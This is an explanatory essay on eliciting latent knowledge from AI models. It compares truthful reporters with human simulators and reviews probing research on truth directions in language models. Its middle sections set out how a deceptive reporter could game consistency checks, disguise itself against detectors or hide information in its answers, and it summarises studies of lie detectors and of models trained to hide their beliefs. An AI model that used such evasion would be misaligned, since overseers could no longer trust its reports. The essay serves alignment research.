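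The counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of making predictions. A Game of Life predictor might work with gliders and then begin to work with individual cells as well, at first giving the new method very little weight. The predictions change smoothly, but the translator needs a whole new set of rules for the cells. If those rules are long, adding a human simulator for that part is simpler. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest, and a developer might not know which questions it answers in which way.

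### When simulation is cheap

The computation argument gave the translator an advantage because it can look up inferences the predictor has already made. This advantage disappears if the human's inferences are easy on the training examples. The simulator then needs a fixed amount of computation, however large the predictor becomes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where almost any answer may require looking at a great many of them. Even a trivial operation on each would take more computation in total than simulating one person watching one video.

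The simulator needs to handle only the training cases, which are chosen so that people can tell what happened. Harder examples help the translator only if translation saves the most time on them, and adding a few shortcuts to the simulator might save more.

Christiano and colleagues add that developers might be able to extract a translator even if translation were not the fastest policy overall. The fastest reporter would only have to contain a translator, possibly mixed with other tricks.

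A penalty that also counts the predictor's computation has its own counterexample. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will clearly believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer at this point, so it needs less of the predictor's computation than the translator, which has to wait for the theft.

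Ordinary training does not penalize computation, and adding a penalty would often make no difference. ARC's sample code for a speed penalty measures how long the reporter runs, with a note that this works only if the reporter's parameters control the running time. In a standard transformer they do not, because every layer runs on every piece of text. A reporter that finishes its work in 10 of 80 layers takes as long to run as one that needs 70. If *T* is the running time and *μ* the penalty per unit of time, the penalized loss is L(*r*) + *μT*, but *T* is the same for every setting of the parameters. The penalty therefore adds the same constant to the loss of both reporters and does not change the gradient.

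This considerably weakens the speed argument as an account of ordinary training. The limit on depth still applies, but it rules out a simulator only if the simulator cannot fit in the remaining layers, and on easy training cases it probably can. Models that write out their reasoning are different, because their parameters do affect how much they write, and a developer can penalize length.

### When the simulator learns to look consistent

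Comparing a reporter's answers across situations can expose a human simulator that treats each situation separately. But if a developer penalizes inconsistency, the reporter that does best might be one that goes beyond imitating people, by predicting which checks they can make and adjusting its answers to pass them.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone would establish the truth. But people often face several consistent accounts of the same facts and choose between them on other grounds, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before.

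They sketch a strategy for the earlier example of memory reads that lead to tampering. The reporter starts with a simulated person's beliefs, then looks for groups of facts where simulation would produce a correlation that reveals it, like the one between tampering and a successful defense. It shifts its answers to offset the correlation while keeping them compatible with the footage, and repeats this for enough groups to avoid most of the penalty. Such a reporter could even appear more consistent than the translator, because the checks come from a human model that has systematic errors.

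The step that takes the most computation is finding where the human model is wrong, which determines which way to shift each answer. Running the full predictor on many inputs would show this but would use up the time the simulator was supposed to save. A model of intermediate size might work instead. If the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate one 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, then a million runs of the intermediate model take about 2 × 10⁶*N* of computation. That is 1/500,000 of the predictor's size, so this approach could still take much less computation than translation.

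The case for the simulator is weakest when the developer checks answers for consistency, and Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large computational advantage. A result from complexity theory lends this some support. When a weak verifier questions one powerful prover, the prover can work out its most convincing answers using a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who cannot communicate have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they cannot work out how even in exponential time. A reporter that doesn't know which of its answers the developer will compare is in a similar position. However, the result concerns the hardest cases, and a developer's checks may be much easier to satisfy.

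### When the simulator is disguised

Several entries in ARC's 2022 contest tried to detect the human simulator by examining its internal computation. Since the simulator reasons as a person would, its computation should resemble that of a model known to predict people. A developer could train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, or measure how little the reporter would have to change to become a good predictor of people. The developer would then penalize reporters if the second model predicted well or the required change was small.

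ARC answered with a deliberately obfuscated simulator. Almost any program has a longer version that does the same thing but is very hard to adapt to any other use. Cryptographers study an extreme form of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC says many people consider possible. Much simpler obfuscation would defeat the contest entries. The obfuscated simulator would not help the second model, because recovering the human model from it could be harder than learning one from scratch.

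A disguise takes extra bits and computation, so it works only if plain simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. With Christiano's figures of 1,000 bits for simulation and 10,000 for translation, the simulator could use nearly 9,000 bits on its disguise and still be shorter than the translator. If the two need about the same bits and computation, as they do when the predictor represents both the truth and people's beliefs, even a small disguise makes the simulator more demanding. ARC had already assumed a large gap in its earlier counterexamples, so it gave these entries only honorable mentions.

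ARC needed stronger assumptions to find counterexamples to the prize-winning entries. One proposal rewards answers that help a second AI. A simulator could pass by hiding information in its wording, but a developer can remove differences in wording and check the answers for consistency. The simulator would then have to hide the information in its choice among possible events that people cannot rule out, and ARC acknowledged that there may be no practical way to do this. Another entry would compress the predictor's state until it can still be used to answer questions but no longer reveals what people would see. A bad reporter could in principle pass this test too, but ARC was unsure whether the computation was feasible and thought the method did make passing harder.

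Ordinary training contains none of these tests, so a simulator that arises there doesn't need extra complexity to pass them and can be as simple and short as possible while still fitting the labels.

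## The case that neither reporter is favored in general

The arguments for the direct translator and the human simulator use much the same calculation, but they reach opposite conclusions because they start from different numbers. One response is that training favors neither in general, and the outcome depends on the details of each case. Two other objections to the choice itself are that a model may have no single set of beliefs for a reporter to translate, and that training could favor the truth but too weakly to rely on.

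### The outcome may depend on the details

In terms of description length, training favors the simulator when

*n* · *g* > D(simulator) − D(translator),

where *n* is the number of labels and *g* is the average number of bits per label that the simulator saves by predicting people's errors. The training method alone determines none of these quantities. The left side depends on the dataset, and the right side depends on what the model already represents. In the earlier made-up examples, the right side was 3,400 bits if the simulator had to describe people from scratch, and −9,000 if it could reuse the predictor's model of them.

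If a model already represents both truth and common opinion, the difference in the bits needed to pick out each is small and can favor either reporter. If truth takes 3 bits and opinion takes 5, the truthful reporter is favored by 2 bits when the labels have no errors, though a single predictable error would reverse this. In another model, opinion might be the more prominent feature, taking 3 bits while truth takes 5, and the human simulator would be favored even with perfect labels.

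*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) mentions a similar case in image recognition. If every training photo of a cow has grass in it and every photo of a camel has sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and would then label a cow on sand as a camel. This outcome depends on the photos, so it does not show that training favors backgrounds over animals in general.

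Which reporter training favors also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano notes that training data contains many examples of agents with ambitious long-term goals, which makes it easier for gradient descent to find such goals. The same could be true of other characters common in human writing, such as honest witnesses and flatterers. Christiano adds that developers have "only very crude tools" to control how models generalize.

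*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that bears on whether models have a general honesty trait. The researchers trained a model on responses that guessed the gender of a text's author. Some responses ended with the true answer and others with a false one, which the researchers arranged either by overwriting the final answer or by selecting responses that already ended that way. They then tested the model on unrelated material, including 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors. Training changed the model's behavior in the same way whether the answers had been true or false. If honesty were a single trait, the two kinds of answer should have changed its behavior in opposite directions. However, a wrong guess about an author may be too much like an ordinary mistake to affect such a trait.

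Those who believe in a general tendency can reply that it only has to hold across the cases that matter. Suppose training produces the translator in 80% of cases with clean labels and 10% of cases with predictable errors. It then does so in 73% of cases overall if nine datasets in ten are clean, and 45% if half are. Developers mostly train similar models on similar data, so an average over what they actually do would still be informative, even though the gap between these figures seems to support the view that everything depends on the details.

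Each side also has a reason to expect training to favor its reporter consistently. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* defends the intuition that the truth should be simple to point to, citing Burns's argument that a few bits are enough. The human simulator's advantage from predictable errors, however, grows with the dataset unless developers correct the errors.

### There may be no single belief to report

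The SmartVault example compares two reporters, but many others would fit the same labels. People can reliably label only statements whose truth is settled, which excludes debatable ones such as "France is hexagonal". For the rest, truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by the scientific community. Developers can add training examples that rule out some of these properties, but to rule out all of them they would need statements they cannot label with confidence.

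Truth and common belief alone are enough to define four reporters:

| The reporter says yes if the statement is | True and believed | False and not believed | True but not believed | False but believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | yes | no |
| believed | yes | no | no | yes |
| both true and believed | yes | no | no | no |
| true or believed, or both | yes | no | yes | yes |

Error-free labels cover only the first two kinds of statement, where all four reporters agree. If a thief has secretly taken the diamond, a reporter that answers yes only to statements that are both true and believed would answer no to both "the diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is gone."

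A developer could catch this contradiction by comparing the answers. But a reporter could avoid it by reversing its answer whenever the question contains a "not". If a statement has a 30% chance of being both true and commonly believed, it has a 70% chance of not being both, and the two add up to 1, just as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the same holds for any property *P*:

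Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1.

This is a problem for Burns's label-free method, which looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Checking the other rules of probability would exclude some properties but would not isolate truth.

A reporter can also be accurate without reporting anything the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle believes the reverse and buys stocks accordingly. A probe's correct answers may likewise play no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore draw on three conditions proposed by Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, the pattern must carry information about the property,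 the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree. A belief-like representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a statement does not change whether the model represents it as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to determine what to write. To test use, a researcher could alter the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" so that they represent the statement as false, then ask whether a $50 or a $75 record player is cheaper. If the model now picks the $75 one, that is evidence that it uses the representation. Use is harder to test in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit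 from true beliefs but would write different things.

A model might also track truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein would say such a model has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Training could then produce the translator for one subject and the simulator for another.

The predictor may also represent the beliefs of people other than the rater. For example, it can predict a theft better if it predicts what the thief believes. A reporter that gives the thief's beliefs would do well in training, since the thief usually knows where the diamond is. This reporter would even reveal a theft hidden behind a fake screen, but it would be wrong if a guard had replaced the diamond with a glass copy and the thief had not noticed. The predictor might also combine the conclusions of several specialized parts, and the reporter might learn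 to read only one part that happened to be right throughout training.

Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, because accurate beliefs can be useful but bring little benefit in some situations. They disagree with critics who argue that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot be tracking the truth. An investor may care only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, as Burns also argued.

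Christiano and colleagues think clear cases can be settled without a definition of belief. They count a reporter's false answer as a failure if all their signs that the model knows the truth are present. One sign is that the model's prediction fits the real world much better than it would fit a world where the reporter's answer was true. They expect researchers to have made significant progress by the time they have a method whose failures are debatable.

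The AI company Anthropic uses a working definition of a model's belief, which is the answer the model gives in a neutral context. It then puts the model under pressure and checks whether the new answer contradicts the first. This measures one kind of dishonesty, but it cannot distinguish a truthful reporter from a human simulator, because a human simulator can give the same false answer with or without pressure.

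Researchers can also check a model's beliefs by reading its written reasoning. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie and on 13 others trained to hide beliefs that their reasoning reveals. All four detectors worked better on the more capable prompted models, but the three that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. The fourth, which judged the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5), partly because Cooney's method of verifying beliefs favored those visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Researchers can therefore establish some models' beliefs well enough to run experiments, but they have no method that works reliably on every model.

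### A tendency is not a guarantee

Even if training tends to find the translator, this would not satisfy ARC, which wants a method that gets an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent.) Such a method has to work in every case, rather than in most. If each training run had an independent 99% chance of finding the translator, the chance that a hundred runs all found it would be only about 37%.

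Rare failures matter more when a system searches for plans that get good answers. Suppose a reporter is truthful about 99.9% of plans and the SmartVault considers 10,000. The reporter will answer falsely for roughly ten. If hiding a theft is easier than preventing one, some of those ten may score higher than any plan that actually prevents theft, in which case the search will choose one of them.

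Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. They also think a method that works in the worst case may be easier to find, since researchers can test ideas on small invented examples instead of waiting for experiments. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment.

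This standard concerns whether training could fail, so it leaves open how often training does fail. Even a thousand experiments in which training found the translator would not satisfy ARC if the next one could still plausibly fail. A person can therefore expect training to favor the translator and still agree with ARC that this is not enough.

People who expect training to favor truthful reporters can reply that the standard excludes too much. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it may completely miss strategies that take advantage of structure in realistic models, and a natural tendency toward truthful reporters would be that kind of structure. Christiano and colleagues write that if inductive bias favored the translator, developers would be in "a really good place" even without a specific remedy for label errors.

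In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup plan. He also says it is "not clear" whether scaling up current training would make models robustly seek reward. ARC now hopes to explain how individual networks work and use those explanations to predict how each will behave in new situations. Such an explanation could show which reporter a particular model had learned, whether or not training generally favors one. But Christiano also thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

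### Points of fact in dispute

Experiments cannot establish a guarantee, but they can test several points on which the views divide:

1. Whether a probe can easily read truth from a model's activations. If a model has no single representation of truth, a probe should fail when the subject or wording changes.
2. Whether truth stands out from what people believe.
3. Whether the truth is still readable in a model trained to answer falsely. If it is, false answers do not mean that the model has lost the information a translator would report.
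4. Whether strong models copy the errors of weak supervisors. If the details decide, the result should vary with the kind of error and the model's earlier training.
5. Whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and whether they do so more or less often as they become more capable.
6. Whether sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit a user's stated view without a good reason, comes from simulating raters or from a simpler habit of agreeing.
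7. Whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, leads it to aim its answers at whatever the grader rewards, even when this differs from both the truth and what people believe.

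## Is truth easy to read from a model's activations?

If a language model represents truth along a single direction in its activations, the direct translator can be as short as a weighted sum and a cutoff. Researchers have looked for such directions since 2022. For simple facts they usually find one, but a direction that works on one kind of statement can fail completely on another.

### Finding a direction with labels

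A researcher starts with statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Most researchers record them at the last word or the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Each statement gives a vector of a few thousand numbers. The simplest way to get a direction is to average the vectors of the true statements, μ₊, and subtract the average for the false ones, μ₋:

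**θ** = μ₊ − μ₋.

The probe classifies a new statement as true if its score **θ** · **x** is positive, where **x** is the statement's activations minus the overall average.

Another common method is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that it can miss the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose a model has only two activations. Truth moves the second one up or down by 1, and an unrelated feature adds the same amount *s* to both. True statements then have activations (*s*, 1 + *s*) and false ones (*s*, −1 + *s*). If *s* averages zero in both groups, the difference of means is (0, 2), which is the direction of truth. But a true statement with *s* = −2 has activations (−2, −1), so the difference-of-means probe gives it a score of −2 and classifies it as false. Logistic regression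 tends toward weights in the ratio −1 to 1, which cancel *s* and classify every statement correctly, but point in a different direction from the one in which truth moves the activations.

To test whether a model uses what the probe reads, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models along the probe's direction while the models judged whether statements translating Spanish words were true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse). For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. A shift that raises the figure for false statements to 0.4 covers 1.2 of the 1.6 gap, so it scores 0.75.

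In the model with 13 billion parameters, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for switching the model's judgment of a translation from false to true, and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression on the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52. So the model uses something along the first direction when it judges a translation, but that may not be truth alone. A direction that separated likely from unlikely text was generally a poor truth probe but still scored 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because the true translations were also the likelier text.

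Likelihood cannot explain all of the results. "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Across such negated statements about cities, truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likelihood did worse than chance where the two diverged. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

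### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which finds a direction without any truth labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, or a question answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The method subtracts the average activations of all the positive versions from each positive version, and does the same for the negative ones. This is meant to remove the obvious difference between the two groups, which is the wording. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the statement and *p*⁻ for its negation. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

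L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this loss zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.2 to "Paris is not in France", the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a total loss of 0.25, and answering 0.9 to both would give 1.45. The method's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here is 0.85, or yes. But a probe that gave 0.2 to the true statement and 0.9 to its negation would also have a loss of 0.05. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored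 each probe both ways and kept the better result, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment to make half of them yes, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS also held up when the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so the wrong answers may have confused it simply by being unusual text.)

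Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature. Sometimes a single pair was enough to find a good direction. They could also find one without the loss, by taking the difference between the two versions in each pair and using the direction along which these differences varied most. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy. The result supports the claim about salience, but it also suggests that the pairs account for most of the accuracy and that the consistency requirement adds little.

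Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on the 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, using simple statements and their negations. One probe reached a loss of only 0.003 but was right just 57% of the time. It assigned an average probability of 0.990 to statements without a negation and 0.012 to statements with one. Its answers were consistent and confident for every pair, but they tracked the presence of a negation rather than truth.

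In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this can happen with any yes-or-no property. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The consistency loss is (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss whatever the property is. They write that the property CCS finds "depends on inductive biases".

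### Negated statements

Training probes on labeled statements doesn't solve the problem with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained small neural networks as probes, using labeled statements on several subjects. At one layer, these probes were 82.1% accurate on scientific facts they had not seen but only 37.3% accurate on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Adding the plain versions of those facts to the training set, along with 550 labeled negations about companies, raised accuracy on the negated ones to only 56.8%.

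An accuracy well below 50% means the probe has latched on to something that goes with truth in plain statements and against it in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such feature could be how closely the things mentioned are associated:

| Statement | True | Closely associated |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
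| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

A probe trained on the first two rows has no way to tell the columns apart.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general direction, **g**, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, **q**, the sides switch when a statement is negated. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In a simplified version of their account, the part of the activations that depends on truth is

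plain statement: *τ*(**g** + **q**)

negated statement: *τ*(**g** − **q**).

The difference of means for plain statements is then 2(**g** + **q**). If **g** and **q** are at right angles, this probe gives a negated statement a score of

2*τ*(|**g**|² − |**q**|²).

The probe works on negations if **g** is longer than **q**, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and reverses true and false if **q** is longer. A researcher who trains on both kinds of statement can estimate **g** separately. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements. In a more realistic test of 52 scenarios in which a model might lie, it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Bürger acknowledges that **g** might still be a combination of other features that happened to track truth in every test.

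Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, however, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they began to work on both kinds of statement.

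The formula accounts for this. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%, so |**q**|² was larger than |**g**|². At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in deeper layers the general direction explained the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues see the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had noticed a similar change in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two were then at right angles in later layers, and finally the same.

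Probes also generalize better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance, which is a low bar, on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 2 13B and with Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Some of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent weakness may come from the choice of layer, because its activations were taken from layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The researchers did rule out that the probes had created the direction themselves. When they replaced the model's parameters with random ones, the probes' AUROCs on the topic they were trained on fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

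### Harder statements and other subjects

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on some topics. The probes also worked on question answering, but less well.

Truth probes do much worse when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the first probe missed information that was in the activations. In arithmetic, probes did well on sums with one operation and much worse on sums with two or three, even when they had trained on sums of that length. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sum, in which case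 there was no latent knowledge to find. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these problems.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement made the truth direction in the middle layers almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But the question also helped probes transfer between subjects. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the question was absent, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when it was included.

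Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar mixture of success and failure in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers to only 50 questions, then chose the answer to each new question that scored highest along this direction. On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 2B reached 66.5% accuracy with this method, up from 44.4% when they chose the answer the model gave the highest probability. Logistic regression on the same 50 questions did about as well. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, school biology and popular misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another. The science direction helped on related school subjects but did not work on misconceptions.

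Two probes can have nearly perpendicular directions and still detect the same representation of truth. Suppose their weights are (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/26, or about 0.04, so they are almost perpendicular. But if only the first activation varies from one statement to the next, the two probes rank all statements identically. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) therefore used a measure of the angle that accounts for how activations vary in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another (*R*² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction).

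Ying and colleagues compared truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one type often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all five did well. They conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from a single type of truth to all five. The narrow directions had more influence on what the model wrote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had also found that training on more varied datasets helped a probe much more than training on more examples.

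By contrast, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that mixing tasks and probes did not fix poor transfer between tasks. They studied whether a model's answers to questions were correct, and found that activations from different tasks formed clearly separate clusters. A general truth direction may be easier to find for statements a model reads than for answers it gives, which matters here because a reporter has to give answers.

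### Why predicting text can produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a model predicts text better if it tracks whether earlier statements were true. They also worked out how a one-layer transformer can do this. Suppose the model has memorized that France goes with Paris and Italy with Rome, and it reads a statement that pairs a country with a capital. The country adds the capital the model expects and subtracts itself. The capital adds the country it belongs to and subtracts itself. For France and Paris, the total is

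(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0.

For France and Rome, it is

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome),

and nothing cancels. (Each name here stands for a vector, and "Paris" as a prediction and "Paris" as an input are really different vectors, which training has to bring into line.) A false statement therefore leaves a longer activation vector than a true one.

The network next divides each vector by its length, which turns this difference in length into a direction. Say the rest of the vector has a squared length of 5, and each of the false statement's four leftover terms adds 1. The lengths are √5 ≈ 2.24 for the true statement and √9 = 3 for the false one. An activation that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.45 after the true statement and 0.33 after the false one, so a linear probe with a cutoff between those values can tell the two apart. In the trained one-layer model, linear probes performed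 at chance before this step and worked after it. The same step makes the model more confident about the next capital if the last one was right.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect large models to work exactly this way, though Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts. When they moved its activations at layer 11 toward the average for true statements, it generally gave correct endings a higher probability, even after a series of false sentences. The mechanism would also help explain which statements probes can classify correctly, because it compares a statement with something the model has memorized. That is enough to check where Paris is, but not to count the German cities in a list.

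### From readable to learned

These results answer one of the main objections to the direct translator, at least for simple facts. ARC worried that translation could get longer without limit as predictors grow. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models have instead represented truth more uniformly. Translation can also be very short. Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction from 50 four-option questions. Given the questions and the method, the only information about truth in that direction is which answers are right, which takes 50 × log₂ 4 = 100 bits. This translator is rough, but a human simulator that had to describe a person from scratch could hardly be as short.

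That a short translator exists does not mean that training on human labels would select it, because another reporter that fits the labels may be just as short. The simplest case shows what decides between them. Start a linear probe with all its weights at zero, and train it by gradient descent on equal numbers of true and false statements. If *η* sets the size of each step, the first step of logistic regression gives the weights

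**w** = (*η*/4)(μ₊ − μ₋),

which is the difference of means again. Each activation gets a weight in proportion to how far apart the two groups are on it.

Suppose truth moves one activation up or down by 1, popular belief moves another by 2, and the two always agree in the training data. The probe's weights on these activations are then in the ratio 1 to 2. For a statement that is true but that people do not believe, the score is proportional to 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false. If the two sizes were swapped, the score would be proportional to 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the probe would classify it as true. The training labels are the same in both cases, and a probe for truth alone would fit them perfectly. Fine-tuning a whole network is more complicated because it changes the activations as well as the weights applied to them.

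Negation provides a real example. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on error-free labels for plain statements. At layer 7, the resulting probe was nearly perfect on those statements and nearly always wrong on negations. In the middle layers, the same method and labels produced a probe that worked on both. Only the relative strength of the two directions had changed. This fits the view that the outcome depends on the details better than it fits a general tendency toward either truthful reporters or human simulators.

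A method that searches activations for truth can also find a more prominent feature instead, even when truth is still readable. Farquhar and colleagues took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Methods that use no labels then mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, although the activations still differed between positive and negative reviews. Labels would have prevented this mistake, because the random words don't predict them, but they would not help against a feature that agrees with every label.

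Ordinary post-training is much more varied than a list of statements about cities. It covers many subjects, includes negations, and mostly consists of questions that ask for a correct answer. Liu, Ying, Poulis and their colleagues found that truth directions became more general under these conditions. Variety should remove reporters that rely on wording or on a single subject, but it cannot remove every rival to a truthful reporter. As Levinstein and Herrmann argued, ruling out some rivals would require labels that people cannot supply with confidence.

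The probe experiments have the same limitation, and Marks and Tegmark say that theirs cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". Probes have done less well in tests on role-play and lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many probes track the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and Cooney found that probes weakened on models trained to lie.

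There is also direct evidence that a model can contain a readable truth direction that its answers don't reflect. On the questions about popular misconceptions, the models that Armstrong and colleagues tested gave the highest probability to the right answer only 29% to 40% of the time. A direction computed from 50 questions of the same kind identified the right answer 72% to 81% of the time. Some of that gain may come from features specific to how this test's right answers are written. The rest comes from information that training had made readable by a weighted sum of activations but had not connected to the model's answers.

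## Does truth stand out from what people believe?

A short translator exists for simple facts. But when truth and human opinion agree on every training example, training tends to pick up whichever is more prominent. The case for the translator therefore requires truth to be both readable and more prominent than human opinion. Researchers can test this only where the two disagree, so they have planted opinions in prompts, used questions that people commonly get wrong, told models stories about mistaken characters, and measured what happens inside a model when it gives in to a user.

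### Opinions in the prompt

In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues showed that a random word could interfere with methods that search for truth without labels. They also tested a more realistic distraction, another person's opinion. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, and the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave a review, and then stated that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random.

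The label-free method CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive or negative. Two simpler methods, one that looks for clusters and one that looks for the direction of greatest variation, had the same result. The activations formed two large groups, one for each opinion Alice might hold, and each group split into smaller ones for positive and negative reviews, so the model represented both features but Alice's opinion was more prominent. A Google model trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when Alice repeated her view several times.

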